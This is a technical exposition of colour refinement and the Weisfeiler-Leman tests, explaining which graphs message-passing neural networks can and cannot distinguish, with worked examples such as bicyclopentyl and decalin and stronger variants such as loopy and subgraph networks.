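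In both graphs, one edge from $c$ leads to another vertex of degree 3, and each of the other two leads through two vertices of degree 2 to a vertex of degree 3. That last vertex is $c$ in the joined triangles and $d$ in the grid. The cover has a new vertex at that point in either case, so the colours do not reflect this difference.

The same construction works with $k$-vertex cycles instead of triangles, turning two joined cycles into one $2k$-vertex cycle with an extra edge between two opposite vertices. For $k=5$, the two graphs are the carbon skeletons of bicyclopentyl and decalin, both C₁₀H₁₈. Bicyclopentyl has two five-atom rings joined by a bond, and decalin has two six-atom rings that share a bond. *A Survey on The Expressive Power of Graph Neural Networks* uses these molecules as a real example of graphs that message-passing networks cannot distinguish. Their stable colours are as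 follows.

| Carbon atom | Number in each molecule | Its carbon neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Junction (three carbon neighbours) | 2 | the other junction and two inner atoms |
| Inner (next to a junction) | 4 | one junction and one outer atom |
| Outer | 4 | one inner and one outer atom |

Other simple quantities do separate the molecules. *Molecular Topological Profile (MOLTOP)* (2024) notes that bicyclopentyl has a bridge, an edge whose removal disconnects the graph, while decalin has none. *Breaking the Limits of Message Passing Graph Neural Networks* (2021) notes that they also differ in the number of closed walks (walks that end where they started) of certain lengths. Bicyclopentyl has 20 closed walks of length 5, since we can go round either ring from any of its five atoms in either direction. Decalin has none, because all its cycles have even length.

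The test can also fail when neither graph has a bridge. Coste and colleagues give such a pair in which one graph has two triangles and the other has none. We can build a pair with the same colour pattern from a cycle with vertices numbered 0 to 9 in order. Adding the edges 1–9 and 4–6 creates two triangles, while adding 1–4 and 6–9 instead creates none. In both cases, each of 1, 4, 6 and 9 gets one of the others as a new neighbour.

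Bamberger's work shows how quickly the number of failures grows. If $G$ has only one cycle, then for each $d$ exactly one connected graph covers $G$ and has $d$ times as many vertices. If $G$ has two independent cycles and colour refinement gives each of its vertices a different colour, there are at least $(d-1)!$ pairwise non-isomorphic graphs of this kind, all with the same colours.

Bamberger tested this with a nine-vertex graph that has two independent cycles. For $d=5$, the formula behind the bound gives at least 93 different graphs with 45 vertices. Bamberger trained five common kinds of message-passing network to tell three of these graphs apart. When all vertices started with the same number, or with their degrees, every network gave all three graphs the same output and so classified 33% correctly. The same networks reached 100% on these training graphs when the starting vectors were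 random numbers or unique identifiers, so they were large enough for the task and had failed only because the graphs had the same colours.

### What networks cannot compute

If two graphs have the same colours but differ in some property, no message-passing network can compute that property on all graphs. Each column below gives the value for the graph with two cycles, separate or joined, and then the value for the graph with one long cycle.

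| Property | Two triangles / six-vertex cycle | Joined triangles / grid | Joined squares / eight-vertex cycle with extra edge | Bicyclopentyl / decalin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Components | 2 / 1 | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 |
| Shortest cycle | 3 / 6 | 3 / 4 | 4 / 5 | 5 / 6 |
| Longest cycle | 3 / 6 | 3 / 6 | 4 / 8 | 5 / 10 |
| Number of cycles | 2 / 1 | 2 / 3 | 2 / 3 | 2 / 3 |
| Number of triangles | 2 / 0 | 2 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
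| Diameter | infinite / 3 | 3 / 3 | 5 / 4 | 5 / 5 |

A network therefore cannot determine whether a graph is connected, how long its cycles are or how many triangles it has. Jegelka also lists the radius, which is 3 for the joined squares and 2 for the eight-vertex cycle with the extra edge, and whether the graph contains a clique of a given size. A clique is a set of vertices that are all neighbours of one another, and a triangle is the simplest case.

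Networks also fail to distinguish some single vertices and edges. The edge $cd$ is a bridge in the joined triangles but not in the grid, although its ends have the same vectors in both graphs. If we put an extra vertex in the middle of this edge, that vertex lies on a cycle in the grid but not in the joined triangles, and its vector is again the same in both.

On forests, the number of components is easy to compute. A tree has one more vertex than edges, so a forest with $n$ vertices and $m$ edges has $n-m$ components. A network with a sum readout can count the vertices and add up their degrees, which gives $2m$. In general,

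$$\text{components}-\text{independent cycles}=n-m.$$

Colour refinement determines the number of components minus the number of independent cycles, but not the two numbers separately. The difference is 0 for the six-vertex cycle, which has one component and one cycle, and also for two disjoint triangles, which have two of each. If a graph is known to be connected, its number of independent cycles is the number of edges minus the number of vertices, plus one.

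### Counting subgraphs

In *On Weisfeiler-Leman Invariance*, Arvind and colleagues determine exactly which subgraph counts are the same in any two graphs with the same colours. Apart from isolated vertices, which we can add to a pattern without changing the answer, the only such patterns are stars and pairs of disjoint edges. The counts for these patterns depend only on the degrees. A single edge is a star with one leaf, and it occurs $m$ times. For $s\geq2$,

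$$\#(\text{stars with } s \text{ leaves})=\sum_v\binom{\deg(v)}{s},\qquad \#(\text{pairs of disjoint edges})=\binom m2-\sum_v\binom{\deg(v)}{2}.$$

The second formula subtracts the pairs of edges that share an endpoint from all pairs. The joined triangles and the grid both have 21 pairs of edges, of which 10 share an endpoint and 11 do not.

This may seem to contradict the earlier result that colour refinement determines the number of homomorphisms from every tree. But a homomorphism can also wrap a path around a triangle. To count four-vertex paths, choose an edge $uv$ for the middle and extend it by one more edge at each end. There are $(\deg(u)-1)(\deg(v)-1)$ ways to do this. The result is a path unless both extensions lead to the same vertex, in which case it is a triangle. We find each triangle three times, once from each of its edges, so

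$$\#P_4+3\cdot\#C_3=\sum_{uv}(\deg(u)-1)(\deg(v)-1).$$

Colour refinement determines the right-hand side, but not how it splits between four-vertex paths and triangles. The sum is 6 for the six-vertex cycle, which has six four-vertex paths and no triangles, and also for two separate triangles, which have no four-vertex paths. It is $8+3\cdot2=14$ for the joined triangles and $14+0=14$ for the grid. In a graph without triangles, the sum is the number of four-vertex paths.

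Colour refinement cannot even determine whether a graph contains a given pattern when the pattern has a cycle. Suppose the pattern has $k$ vertices and a cycle of length $\ell$. Arvind and colleagues take a $(k-1)$-regular graph $X$ on $n$ vertices in which every cycle is longer than $\ell$, and compare $k$ copies of $X$ with $n$ copies of the complete graph $K_k$. Both graphs are $(k-1)$-regular on $kn$ vertices, so colour refinement cannot distinguish them. Only the second contains the pattern, because $X$ has no cycle of length $\ell$.

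The proof for trees other than stars generalises the example of the six-vertex cycle and two triangles. Such a tree $T$ has a longest path that starts with four vertices $v_1,v_2,v_3,v_4$. Merging $v_1$ with $v_4$ creates a graph $T'$ with a triangle and one vertex fewer than $T$. Two copies of $T'$ cannot contain $T$, because each copy is too small. Exchanging one edge of the triangle between the copies, as before, produces a graph that has the same colours but contains $T$. If $T$ is the path $P_4$, then $T'$ is the triangle and the exchange produces the six-vertex cycle.

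The remaining patterns consist of several separate stars. For three of them, $P_3+P_2$, $P_3+2P_2$ and $2P_3$, colour refinement determines whether the pattern occurs but not how often. For example, $P_3+P_2$ occurs 12 times in the six-vertex cycle and 18 times in two triangles. Each of the others can occur in one graph and be absent from another that colour refinement cannot distinguish from it. For example, the joined squares contain a star with three leaves and a separate $P_3$, but the eight-vertex cycle with an extra edge does not.

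These results count copies of a pattern that may have extra edges between their vertices. If we count only copies without extra edges, the theorem fails even for the star with two leaves. The six-vertex cycle has six such copies, but two triangles have none, because the ends of every three-vertex path in a triangle are adjacent.

### Vertex and edge labels

Labels can separate graphs that would otherwise get the same colours. There are 64 ways to label the numbered vertices of a six-vertex cycle red or blue. The argument for graphs with one cycle also works with labels, so the labelled cycle can get the same colours as two labelled triangles only if its labels repeat every three steps. This is true of 8 of the 64 labellings, and colour refinement identifies the other 56.

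Coste and colleagues prove that giving one vertex a unique label is enough for colour refinement to distinguish any two non-isomorphic connected outerplanar graphs, which we can draw without crossings and with every vertex on the outer boundary. Bicyclopentyl and decalin are both such graphs, so the test can distinguish them if we replace one carbon atom in each with nitrogen. But if nitrogen replaces both junction atoms, the labels only repeat what the degrees already determine, and the test again fails to distinguish the two molecules, which now have the formula C₈H₁₆N₂. Coste and colleagues also show that one marked vertex is not always enough for graphs of treewidth 2.

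Labels do not help if they repeat in the same way in both graphs. Suppose that the labels around the six-vertex cycle are A, B, C, A, B, C, and that each of two triangles has one vertex with each label. In both graphs, every vertex then has one neighbour with each of the other two labels. Jegelka gives another labelled pair in which only one graph is connected. *Empowering GNNs via Edge-Aware Weisfeiler-Leman Algorithm* (Liu, Yu and Ji, 2022) contains drawings of several more.

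Edge labels, such as the types of chemical bonds, work in a similar way. A network can combine each neighbour's vector with the label of the edge that leads to it. If single and double bonds alternate around a six-atom ring, the labels distinguish it from any two triangles, because bonds cannot alternate around a ring with an odd number of atoms. If all six bonds are labelled "aromatic", the labels no longer help. Alternating bonds also do not distinguish the eight-atom ring of cyclooctatetraene from two separate four-atom rings of cyclobutadiene, since every carbon atom in both cases has one single and one double bond within its ring.

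The exchange of edges between two copies of a graph works with any labels, because each edge has the same label as its copy. However detailed the labels are, two copies of a connected graph with a cycle have the same colours as some connected graph. Networks that use more than each vertex's immediate neighbours can separate some of these pairs, but Chen, Zhang and Wang (2025), in *On the Expressive Power of Subgraph Graph Neural Networks*, note that even if each vertex uses the whole subgraph within $k$ steps, the network cannot distinguish two cycles of length $2k+2$ from one of length $4k+4$.

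## Which graphs with cycles are still identified?

Colour refinement identifies many graphs with cycles, including the triangle, the five-vertex cycle and almost all large graphs. In 2015, Arvind and colleagues and Kiefer and colleagues independently showed that it identifies a graph exactly when there is only one way, up to isomorphism, to arrange the edges within and between the cells of the graph's stable partition. Checking this takes about as long as running colour refinement.

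### Swapping edges without changing colours

All vertices in a cell have the same number of neighbours in any given cell. If we rearrange the edges inside one cell, or between two cells, without changing these numbers, each vertex gains a neighbour of the same colour for every one it loses. Every vertex therefore gets the same colour in each round as it did before. If the new graph is not isomorphic to the old one, colour refinement identifies neither.

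Take a cell with $s$ vertices, each with $d$ neighbours inside the cell. No such swap is possible if the cell contains

- no edges or all possible edges,
- a matching (separate edges that together cover all the vertices) or the complement of one, which has an edge exactly where the matching has none, or
- a five-vertex cycle.

To see why no others are identified, we can assume at most half of the possible edges are present, since otherwise we can rearrange the missing edges instead. Let $d\geq2$. We get a connected graph by placing the vertices in a circle and joining each to those nearest to it (and, if $d$ is odd, to the one opposite). If $s\geq 2d+2$, there is also a disconnected one, in which $d+1$ vertices form a complete graph and the rest form another graph in which every vertex has degree $d$.

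This leaves $s=2d+1$. Every such graph is connected, since two components would need at least $2d+2$ vertices, and $d$ must be even because $sd$ is twice the number of edges. For $d\geq4$, Kiefer and colleagues take two complete graphs with $d$ vertices each, join half the vertices of one to half the vertices of the other in pairs, and connect the remaining $d$ vertices to a new vertex. Only the new vertex lies outside every complete graph with $d$ vertices, whereas all vertices of the circular graph are interchangeable, so the two graphs are not isomorphic. For $d=2$ and $s=5$, the five-vertex cycle is the only possible graph. Arvind and colleagues take the list from a 1975 theorem by Johnson and point out that its statement omits the five-vertex cycle.

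Between two cells, there may be no edges, all possible edges, or disjoint stars of equal size with their centres in one cell and their leaves in the other. The complement is also allowed, where two vertices from different cells are neighbours exactly when the stars do not join them. In any other case, if at most half of the possible edges are present, they can form either a connected or a disconnected graph. If more than half are present, the same is true of the missing edges. For example, if both cells have four vertices and each vertex has two neighbours in the other cell, the edges form either an eight-vertex cycle or two squares.

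### How the cells may connect

Even if every cell and every pair of cells passes, a swap may still change how they fit together. Call two cells linked if some but not all of the possible edges run between them, and draw a map of the cells with a line for each link. Call a cell special if it contains a matching with at least two edges, the complement of such a matching, or a five-vertex cycle. Each of these can lie on the same vertices in several ways, whereas a cell with no edges or all edges leaves no choice. The criterion of Arvind and colleagues has three further conditions for each connected piece of the map:

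1. The piece has no cycles.
2. The cells never become smaller as we move away from a smallest cell.
3. There is at most one special cell, and no cell in the piece is smaller than it.

Without these conditions, colour refinement can fail to identify a graph. For example, a six-vertex cycle labelled A, B, C, A, B, C in order has three cells of two vertices each, and its map is a triangle. Swapping the B endpoints of the two edges between A and B gives two separate triangles, which colour refinement can't distinguish from the original cycle. In general, if linked cells of equal size form a cycle in the map, their edges can close up after one trip around it or only after several.

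An eight-vertex cycle labelled red, white, blue, white, red, white, blue, white has a map that is a path of cells with sizes 2, 4 and 2. Each red or blue vertex is next to two white ones. If the red and blue vertices divide the white ones into the same two pairs, the edges form two squares, and otherwise they form the eight-vertex cycle. Colour refinement cannot distinguish these two graphs. The same re-pairing works whenever larger cells lie between smaller ones, so a graph is also not identified if its map contains a cycle of cells of different sizes.

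An eight-vertex cycle labelled red, red, blue, blue, red, red, blue, blue has two special cells, one of each colour. The red vertices form two pairs of neighbours, as do the blue vertices, and each red vertex has one blue neighbour. We can connect each red pair to a single blue pair, which gives two squares, or to both blue pairs, which gives the eight-vertex cycle.

The two-by-three grid has a special cell that is too large. This cell consists of the four corners, which form two pairs of neighbours, and it is linked to a cell with only two vertices, the middle ones. Each middle vertex is next to two corners, which belong to different pairs in the grid but to the same pair in the joined triangles.

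If a graph meets all the conditions, we can match it with any graph that has the same colours, much as we did for forests. In each piece of the map, we start at the special cell, or at a smallest cell if there is none, and work outwards. Unlinked cells cause no conflict, because either all or none of the possible edges run between them.

### Flipping the dense parts

Kiefer and colleagues' version uses an operation they call a flip. We first run colour refinement and keep the final colours as labels. If more than half of the possible edges between vertices of the same colour are present, we delete them and add the missing ones. We do the same for the edges between each pair of colours. Colour refinement identifies the original graph exactly when the flipped graph, with its labels, is a disjoint union of trees and bouquets, and no two bouquets are isomorphic. A bouquet consists of five copies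 of one rooted tree whose roots form a five-vertex cycle.

The two versions agree because, after the flip, the edges between linked cells form stars that open outwards from the starting cell. Each vertex of the starting cell is the root of a tree, and all these trees have the same shape. If the starting cell has no edges inside it, the trees are separate. If it contains a matching, the matching joins the trees in pairs, and each pair forms a larger tree. If it contains a five-vertex cycle, the cycle joins the trees into a bouquet. Two isomorphic bouquets are not allowed because we can rearrange their two five-vertex cycles into one ten-vertex cycle.

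If the flip is a forest, the criterion follows from the theorem on labelled forests. Let $H$ be a graph with the same colours as $G$. The cells of $H$ match those of $G$ in size and in numbers of neighbours, so we flip the same parts in both graphs, and the flips also have the same colours. Since the flip of $G$ is a labelled forest, the flip of $H$ is isomorphic to it. Reversing both flips shows that $H$ is isomorphic to $G$.

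### Examples

| Graph | Sizes of the cells | Flip | Identified? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triangle with a leaf on each vertex | 3, 3 | three separate edges | yes |
| $C_4$ | 4 | two separate edges | yes |
| $C_5$ | 5 | $C_5$, a bouquet | yes |
| $k\geq2$ triangles that share one vertex | 1, $2k$ | a single vertex and $k$ separate edges | yes |
| $C_6$ with a leaf on every second vertex | 3, 3, 3 | three copies of $P_3$ | yes |
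| $C_6$ with a leaf on each vertex | 6, 6 | unchanged, with a six-vertex cycle | no |
| Two-by-three grid | 2, 4 | six-vertex cycle | no |
| $K_{3,3}$ | 6 | two triangles | no |

The six-vertex cycle with a leaf on each vertex breaks the condition on what a cell may contain, because the cycle's vertices form a cell of six in which each vertex has two neighbours. Two triangles with a leaf on each vertex have the same colours as this graph. $K_{3,3}$ breaks the same condition. The triangular prism has the same colours as $K_{3,3}$, and its flip is a six-vertex cycle. The grid breaks the condition that a special cell must be the smallest in its piece. Decalin also breaks it, because its four outer carbon atoms form a special cell of two neighbouring pairs, while the cell of junction atoms has only two members.

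Colour refinement identifies some graphs with many cycles but fails to identify some with only one. For example, it identifies the graph formed by any number of triangles joined at a single vertex. Every three-vertex path in this graph uses the shared vertex, so no two such paths are disjoint, and Arvind and colleagues proved in 2018 that colour refinement identifies every graph without two disjoint three-vertex paths. A graph that contains this pattern, $2P_3$, therefore cannot have the same colours as one that does not, so colour refinement can detect the pattern even though it cannot count it.

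For connected graphs with one cycle, Verbitsky and Zhukovskii turn the criterion into a rule about lengths. Let the cycle have length $\ell$, and let $p$ be the smallest number of steps after which the trees attached to it repeat. Another graph with the same colours would have to consist of shorter cycles whose lengths are multiples of $p$ and add up to $\ell$. Every cycle has at least three vertices, so this is impossible in exactly three cases:

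- $p=\ell$,
- $p=1$ and $\ell$ is 3, 4 or 5, or
- $p=2$ and $\ell$ is 4 or 6.

This explains why colour refinement identifies the six-vertex cycle with six leaves once every second leaf is removed. Vertices with and without a leaf then alternate around the cycle, which is impossible in a triangle because it has an odd number of vertices.

Verbitsky and Zhukovskii also show that if colour refinement identifies each component of a graph, it identifies the whole graph exactly when no two components with cycles have the same universal cover. Adding a tree as a new component therefore never stops a graph from being identified, but adding a second copy of a component with a cycle always does.

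### Testing a graph

Arvind and colleagues turn the criterion into an algorithm that runs in time $O((n+m)\log n)$:

1. Compute the stable partition.
2. Pick one vertex from each cell and count its neighbours in every cell. These counts and the sizes of the cells determine what each cell contains and what runs between any two.
3. Search the map of linked cells, starting each piece from a smallest cell. Check that the piece has no cycles, that the sizes never shrink on the way out, and that any special cell is the only one and has the smallest size.

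Before 2015, the best known general method did not run in polynomial time. By the theorem of Immerman and Lander, the algorithm also decides whether some C² sentence defines a given graph. Arvind and colleagues prove that this problem, like recognising compact graphs, is P-hard, so a fast parallel algorithm is unlikely.

Before training, the test also shows whether a message-passing network with suitable functions and enough layers could distinguish a given graph from every other graph.

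### Almost all graphs pass

Babai, Erdős and Selkow (1980), in *Random Graph Isomorphism*, studied graphs chosen uniformly at random from all graphs on $n$ numbered vertices. Their result implies that the proportion of these graphs that colour refinement identifies tends to 1 as $n$ grows, and that two rounds are almost always enough.

They first prove that the $n^{0.15}$ highest degrees are almost surely all different. When they are, and $n is large, each of the $r=3\log_2 n$ vertices of highest degree has its own colour after round 1. In round 2, the colour of any other vertex determines which of these $r$ vertices are its neighbours. Two given vertices have the same neighbours among them with probability about $2^{-r}=n^{-3}$. There are fewer than $n^2/2$ pairs, so the expected number of pairs that agree is less than about $1/(2n)$. All vertices therefore almost surely have different colours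 after two rounds. Every cell then has only one vertex, so there are no edges to swap and the graph passes.

Babai and colleagues show that their algorithm fails with probability at most $n^{-1/7}$ for large $n$. The proof concerns enormous graphs, since $n^{0.15}$ is larger than $3\log_2 n$ only when $n$ exceeds about $2\times10^{14}$. They describe the algorithm as extremely naive and not intended for practical use. Soon afterwards, Babai and Kučera proved that colour refinement fails with probability exponentially small in $n$.

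A random graph of this kind is dense, with an average degree of about $n/2$, whereas an atom in a molecule has only a few neighbours. Verbitsky and Zhukovskii show that in sparse random graphs, whose average degree stays bounded as $n$ grows, colour refinement almost surely identifies the part made up of components with two or more cycles. Only components with exactly one cycle can cause a failure, for example if two of them are triangles. The probability that colour refinement identifies the whole graph stays bounded away from both 0 and 1.

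*Smoothed analysis for graph isomorphism* starts from an arbitrary graph and, for each pair of vertices, adds the edge if it is missing or deletes it if it is present, with probability slightly above $(\ln n)/n$. Colour refinement then almost surely gives every vertex a different colour. A much lower probability may not be enough. If the original graph consists of 3-regular components with at most ten vertices each and the probability is $(\ln n)/(20n)$, many components stay unchanged, and colour refinement cannot separate their vertices.

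### Forests and symmetry

The proof for random graphs works because they almost never have any symmetry, but colour refinement can identify a forest even when it is highly symmetric. A star with 20 leaves has $20!$ automorphisms, about $2.4\times10^{18}$, and colour refinement can never separate its leaves from one another. It still identifies the star, since there is only one way to attach 20 leaves to one centre. The theorem for forests also covers every forest, including the repetitive trees that a statement about almost all graphs could miss.

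Forests remain forests, and so stay identified, when we delete edges or take several copies. An identified graph with cycles can stop being identified in both cases. For example, deleting the edges to the three leaves of the fifth graph in the table leaves $C_6$ and three isolated vertices, which colour refinement cannot distinguish from two triangles and three isolated vertices. Taking the complement always preserves identification, so the complement of every forest is identified, even though it usually has many cycles.

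Cheng (2025), in *Breaking the Symmetries of Amenable Graphs*, computes two measures of symmetry in time $O((n+m)\log n)$ for every graph that colour refinement identifies. The distinguishing number is the smallest number of labels we need to label the vertices so that only the identity automorphism preserves the labels. The fixing number is the smallest number of vertices we must fix to rule out every other automorphism. No polynomial-time algorithm is known for either number on general graphs.

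The algorithm treats each piece of the map separately, since the automorphisms of different pieces are independent. Replacing the edges inside a cell, or between two cells, with their complement does not change the automorphisms that keep every vertex in its cell. Cheng uses this to turn each piece into a "jellyfish graph", which has a head with identical rooted trees attached to its vertices as legs. The head is a five-vertex cycle, a complete graph or the complement of a matching. If the legs have no symmetry of their own, the fixing number of the jellyfish is that of its head. Otherwise it is the number of legs times the fixing number of one leg.

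The triangle with a leaf on each vertex is a jellyfish graph. Its head is the triangle and its legs are single edges, which have no symmetry once we fix their roots. To remove all symmetry from the graph, we must fix two vertices, as for the triangle alone. If we use labels instead, the triangle alone needs three, but the triangle with leaves needs only two. Two labels give four ways to label the ends of an edge, and the three legs need only three of them.

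The fixing number is also the number of vertices we must mark to give every vertex its own colour. An identified graph stays identified after we add labels, so its cells are still its orbits. Once we give different labels to enough vertices to rule out all symmetry, every orbit, and therefore every cell, has one vertex. We must mark 19 leaves of the star, but only one end of a path of any length.

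## Which stronger networks extend the guarantee beyond forests?

The theorem on forests is the first case of a more general one. Forests are the graphs of treewidth at most 1, and $k$-WL, the test that colours $k$-tuples of vertices, identifies every graph of treewidth at most $k$. Since this test takes a lot of computation, researchers have looked for smaller changes to message passing, such as reading short cycles, adding pattern counts or marking one vertex at a time. Most of these methods have a weaker guarantee. Some are complete on a class, so they distinguish its members from one another but may not distinguish them from graphs outside it. For others, researchers have proved only which patterns they can count.

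### Treewidth

A tree decomposition of a graph is a tree in which each node holds a set of the graph's vertices, called a bag. The two ends of every edge must share a bag, and the bags that contain a given vertex must form a connected part of the tree. The width of a decomposition is the size of its largest bag minus one. The treewidth of a graph is the smallest width among its decompositions.

A tree with at least one edge has treewidth 1, because we can use one bag per edge. A graph with a cycle has treewidth at least 2. The six-vertex cycle has treewidth exactly 2, because if we number its vertices in order, the bags {1,2,3}, {1,3,4}, {1,4,5} and {1,5,6}, arranged in a path, form a decomposition of width 2. The complete graph with $k$ vertices has treewidth $k-1$, and the square grid with $k$ rows has treewidth $k$.

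### Colouring tuples of vertices

As before, we number the tests so that $k$-WL corresponds to counting logic with $k+1$ variables. For $k\geq2$, the test first colours each $k$-tuple of vertices by which of its entries are equal and which are neighbours. In each round, for every vertex $w$, it replaces each entry of the tuple in turn with $w$ and lists the colours of the $k$ resulting tuples. The tuple's new colour is its old colour together with the multiset of these lists.

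Many machine learning papers use another convention, which Yang explains. Their version of the test collects the colours for each position separately, so it does not record which replacements used the same $w$, and it needs one more dimension to have the same power. Their "3-WL" is therefore as powerful as our 2-WL, and their "2-WL" is no stronger than colour refinement.

2-WL distinguishes the six-vertex cycle from two triangles in one round. Each graph has twelve ordered pairs of neighbours. Every such pair has a common neighbour in the triangles, but none does in the cycle.

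Kiefer and Neuen (2019), in *The Power of the Weisfeiler-Leman Algorithm to Decompose Graphs*, prove that $k$-WL identifies every graph of treewidth at most $k$ for $k\geq2$. The case $k=1$ is the theorem on forests. Their proof uses a version of Hella's pairing game in which a challenger places $k+1$ pebbles on each graph to expose a difference. The challenger keeps $k$ pebbles on vertices whose removal splits the graph into pieces. If the graphs are not isomorphic, one of them has more pieces of some shape, and the challenger puts the spare pebble inside such a piece, breaking it into smaller ones. Because the treewidth is at most $k$, the challenger can choose a vertex so that each smaller piece touches at most $k$ of the pebbles, which frees one pebble for the next step. The challenger repeats this until the pieces are small enough for the difference to be visible.

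Kiefer and Neuen also find graphs of treewidth $k$ that need a dimension of roughly $k/2$, so the dimension cannot be lowered much further. On a graph with $n$ vertices, the $k$-dimensional test stores $n^k$ colours and takes $O(n^{k+1}\log n)$ time.

Colouring pairs of edges instead of pairs of vertices gives a somewhat stronger test. Colour refinement is weaker on edges than on vertices, but Yang proves the reverse for 2-WL. On connected graphs other than the triangle and the three-leaf star, the edge version of 2-WL distinguishes everything that the vertex version does, and more. It can also count complete subgraphs with four vertices. It therefore separates the Shrikhande graph, which has none, from the 4×4 rook graph, which has eight. The vertex version cannot separate these two 16-vertex graphs.

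### From counting to completeness

Dell and colleagues proved that $k$-WL fails to distinguish two graphs exactly when every graph of treewidth at most $k$ has equally many homomorphisms into both. Several methods that need less computation have guarantees of the same form, but for a smaller class of patterns. If the class of patterns contains all subgraphs of its members, a Lovász-style argument shows that the method distinguishes any two non-isomorphic graphs in the class.

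Suppose that $G$ and $H$ belong to the class and have equal homomorphism counts from every graph in it. The image of each homomorphism from $F$ to $G$ is a subgraph of $G$, which also belongs to the class. If we group the homomorphisms by image, $\hom(F,G)$ becomes a sum over the copies in $G$ of $F$ and of smaller graphs in the class. By induction from the smallest graphs upwards, $G$ and $H$ contain equally many copies of every graph in the class. Each therefore contains a copy of the other, so they are isomorphic. The argument fails if $H$ lies outside the class, because some of its subgraphs may also lie outside it.

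### Reading short cycles

In 2024, Paolino, Maskey and colleagues, in *Weisfeiler and Leman Go Loopy*, extended colour refinement so that it can see short cycles. A vertex $v$ still reads its neighbours, but it also reads the paths that lead from one neighbour to another without passing through $v$. Together with $v$, a path with $r$ edges forms a cycle of length $r+2$. In the $r$-loopy test, the new colour of $v$ consists of

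- its old colour,
- the multiset of its neighbours' colours, and
- for each length from 1 to $r$, the multiset of colour sequences along the paths of that length.

For $r=0$, the $r$-loopy test is colour refinement. The 1-loopy test separates the six-vertex cycle from two triangles in the first round, because the two neighbours of a vertex are adjacent in a triangle but not in the six-vertex cycle.

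A cactus is a graph in which every edge lies on at most one cycle. The carbon skeleton of bicyclopentyl is a cactus, but that of decalin is not, because its two rings share a bond. Paolino and colleagues prove that the $r$-loopy test determines the number of homomorphisms to a graph from every cactus whose cycles have at most $r+2$ vertices, whereas colour refinement does this only for forests. Every subgraph of such a cactus is also such a cactus, so the test also distinguishes any two of them that are not isomorphic.

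The test also determines how many cycles of each length up to $r+2$ a graph contains. With $r=3$ it therefore distinguishes bicyclopentyl, which has two five-atom rings, from decalin, which has none. 2-WL cannot count cycles with more than seven vertices, so the 6-loopy test can separate some graphs that 2-WL cannot. In a tree, every path between two neighbours of $v$ passes through $v$, so the test's only extra work there is searching for paths that avoid $v$.

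### Pattern counts as features

Another option is to leave message passing unchanged and add homomorphism counts from a few rooted patterns to the starting vectors, as Barceló and colleagues do. With the triangle as the only pattern, the count is 2 for every vertex of the two triangles and 0 for every vertex of the six-vertex cycle, so the two graphs already have different starting vectors.

With suitable functions and enough layers, the networks determine the number of homomorphisms from every graph formed by attaching any number of copies of the patterns to the vertices of a tree. With the triangle as the pattern, this includes triangles that hang from a tree by one corner, but not triangles with branches at all three corners. The 1-loopy test covers both kinds because it uses the current colours around each triangle in every round, while an added count never changes.

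If the patterns have treewidth at most $k$, these networks distinguish no more than $k$-WL does. Barceló and colleagues also prove that, for $k\geq2$, no finite set of patterns reaches the full power of $k$-WL. For example, suppose we add the counts for all cycles with up to $\ell$ vertices. A graph made of two cycles of length $\ell+1$ and a single cycle of length $2\ell+2$ still have equal counts at every vertex, because no pattern is long enough to go all the way round these cycles. However, 2-WL distinguishes the two graphs for every $\ell$.

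The user has to choose the patterns, and two of the paper's results help. Adding the next longer cycle always increases the power of a set of cycles. A pattern made by joining two smaller patterns at their roots adds nothing if the set already contains both.

### Reading whole neighbourhoods

In Chen and colleagues' 2025 paper on subgraph networks, each layer updates a vertex $v$ by applying a learned function to the subgraph formed by all vertices within $k$ steps of $v$, with their current vectors and with $v$ as the root. In practice this function is often a smaller message-passing network. The theory assumes that the function can separate any two neighbourhoods that are not isomorphic.

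For $k=1$, these networks are complete on connected graphs without cycles longer than three. These graphs are cacti whose cycles are all triangles, because two triangles that share an edge contain a four-vertex cycle. The 1-loopy test has the same guarantee on them.

For $k\geq2$ the theorem allows cycles of length up to $2k+1$, but it also assumes that no vertex has two vertices of the same final colour at distance exactly $k$. This excludes many symmetric graphs. For $k=2$ it excludes the five-vertex cycle and also the star with three leaves, where each leaf is two steps from the other two, which share a final colour. Colour refinement nevertheless identifies both graphs. Chen and colleagues leave open whether the theorem needs this condition.

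Chen and colleagues tested a variant that needs less computation, in which each vertex receives the vectors of the vertices within $k$ steps and their distances, but not the edges between them. This variant cannot separate the triangular prism from $K_{3,3}$ for any $k$, because every vertex of either graph has three vertices at distance 1 and two at distance 2. The task was to predict a chemical property of molecules from the ZINC database, most of which have a longest cycle of six atoms. The mean error was 0.459 for $k=1$, 0.054 for $k=4$ and 0.058 with no limit on distance. Chen and colleagues see this as support for their theory, which led them to expect an improvement around $k=3$. But a GIN, which also uses only direct neighbours, had an error of 0.088, so the inability to detect cycles can explain only a small part of the error at $k=1$.

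### Marking a vertex

Giving one vertex a unique label breaks the symmetry that makes colour refinement fail. We mark one vertex in the six-vertex cycle and one in the pair of triangles. In the table, "near" vertices are adjacent to the marked vertex, and "far" vertices are the other unmarked ones.

| Round | Six-vertex cycle | Two triangles |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | marked: one; unmarked: five | marked: one; unmarked: five |
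| 1 | marked: one; near: two; far: three | marked: one; near: two; far: three |
| 2 | near:{marked, far} two; far:{near, far} two; far:{far, far} one | near:{marked, near} two; far:{far, far} three |

The graphs differ in round 2, because the near vertices are adjacent to each other only in the triangle. Without the mark, the final colours of a connected graph determine only the ratios between its cell sizes. The mark helps because the marked vertex is alone in its cell. That cell therefore has size 1, and the ratios determine the size of every other cell in its component.

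*Bounding the Weisfeiler–Leman Dimension via a Depth Analysis of I/R-Trees* (Kiefer and Neuen, 2024) gives the general rule that if $k$-WL identifies a graph with one vertex marked, then $(k+1)$-WL identifies the graph without the mark. $(k+1)$-WL uses tuples with one more vertex, and keeping that vertex fixed has the same effect as marking it. For example, colour refinement identifies the six-vertex cycle with one marked vertex, because the labels give each vertex's distance from the mark, so 2-WL identifies the unmarked cycle.

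If a network marks an arbitrary vertex, its output may depend on how a computer stores the graph. Soeteman and ten Cate (2025), in *Logical Expressiveness of Graph Neural Networks with Hierarchical Node Individualization*, avoid this by marking every vertex in turn. Their networks have a depth $d$, and depth 0 is ordinary message passing. At depth $d$, the network does the following for each vertex $v$:

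1. It makes a copy of the graph and marks $v$ in it.
2. It runs a network of depth $d-1$ on this copy.
3. It appends the resulting vector of $v$ to the vector that $v$ has in the original graph.

An ordinary message-passing network then runs on the original graph with these longer vectors.

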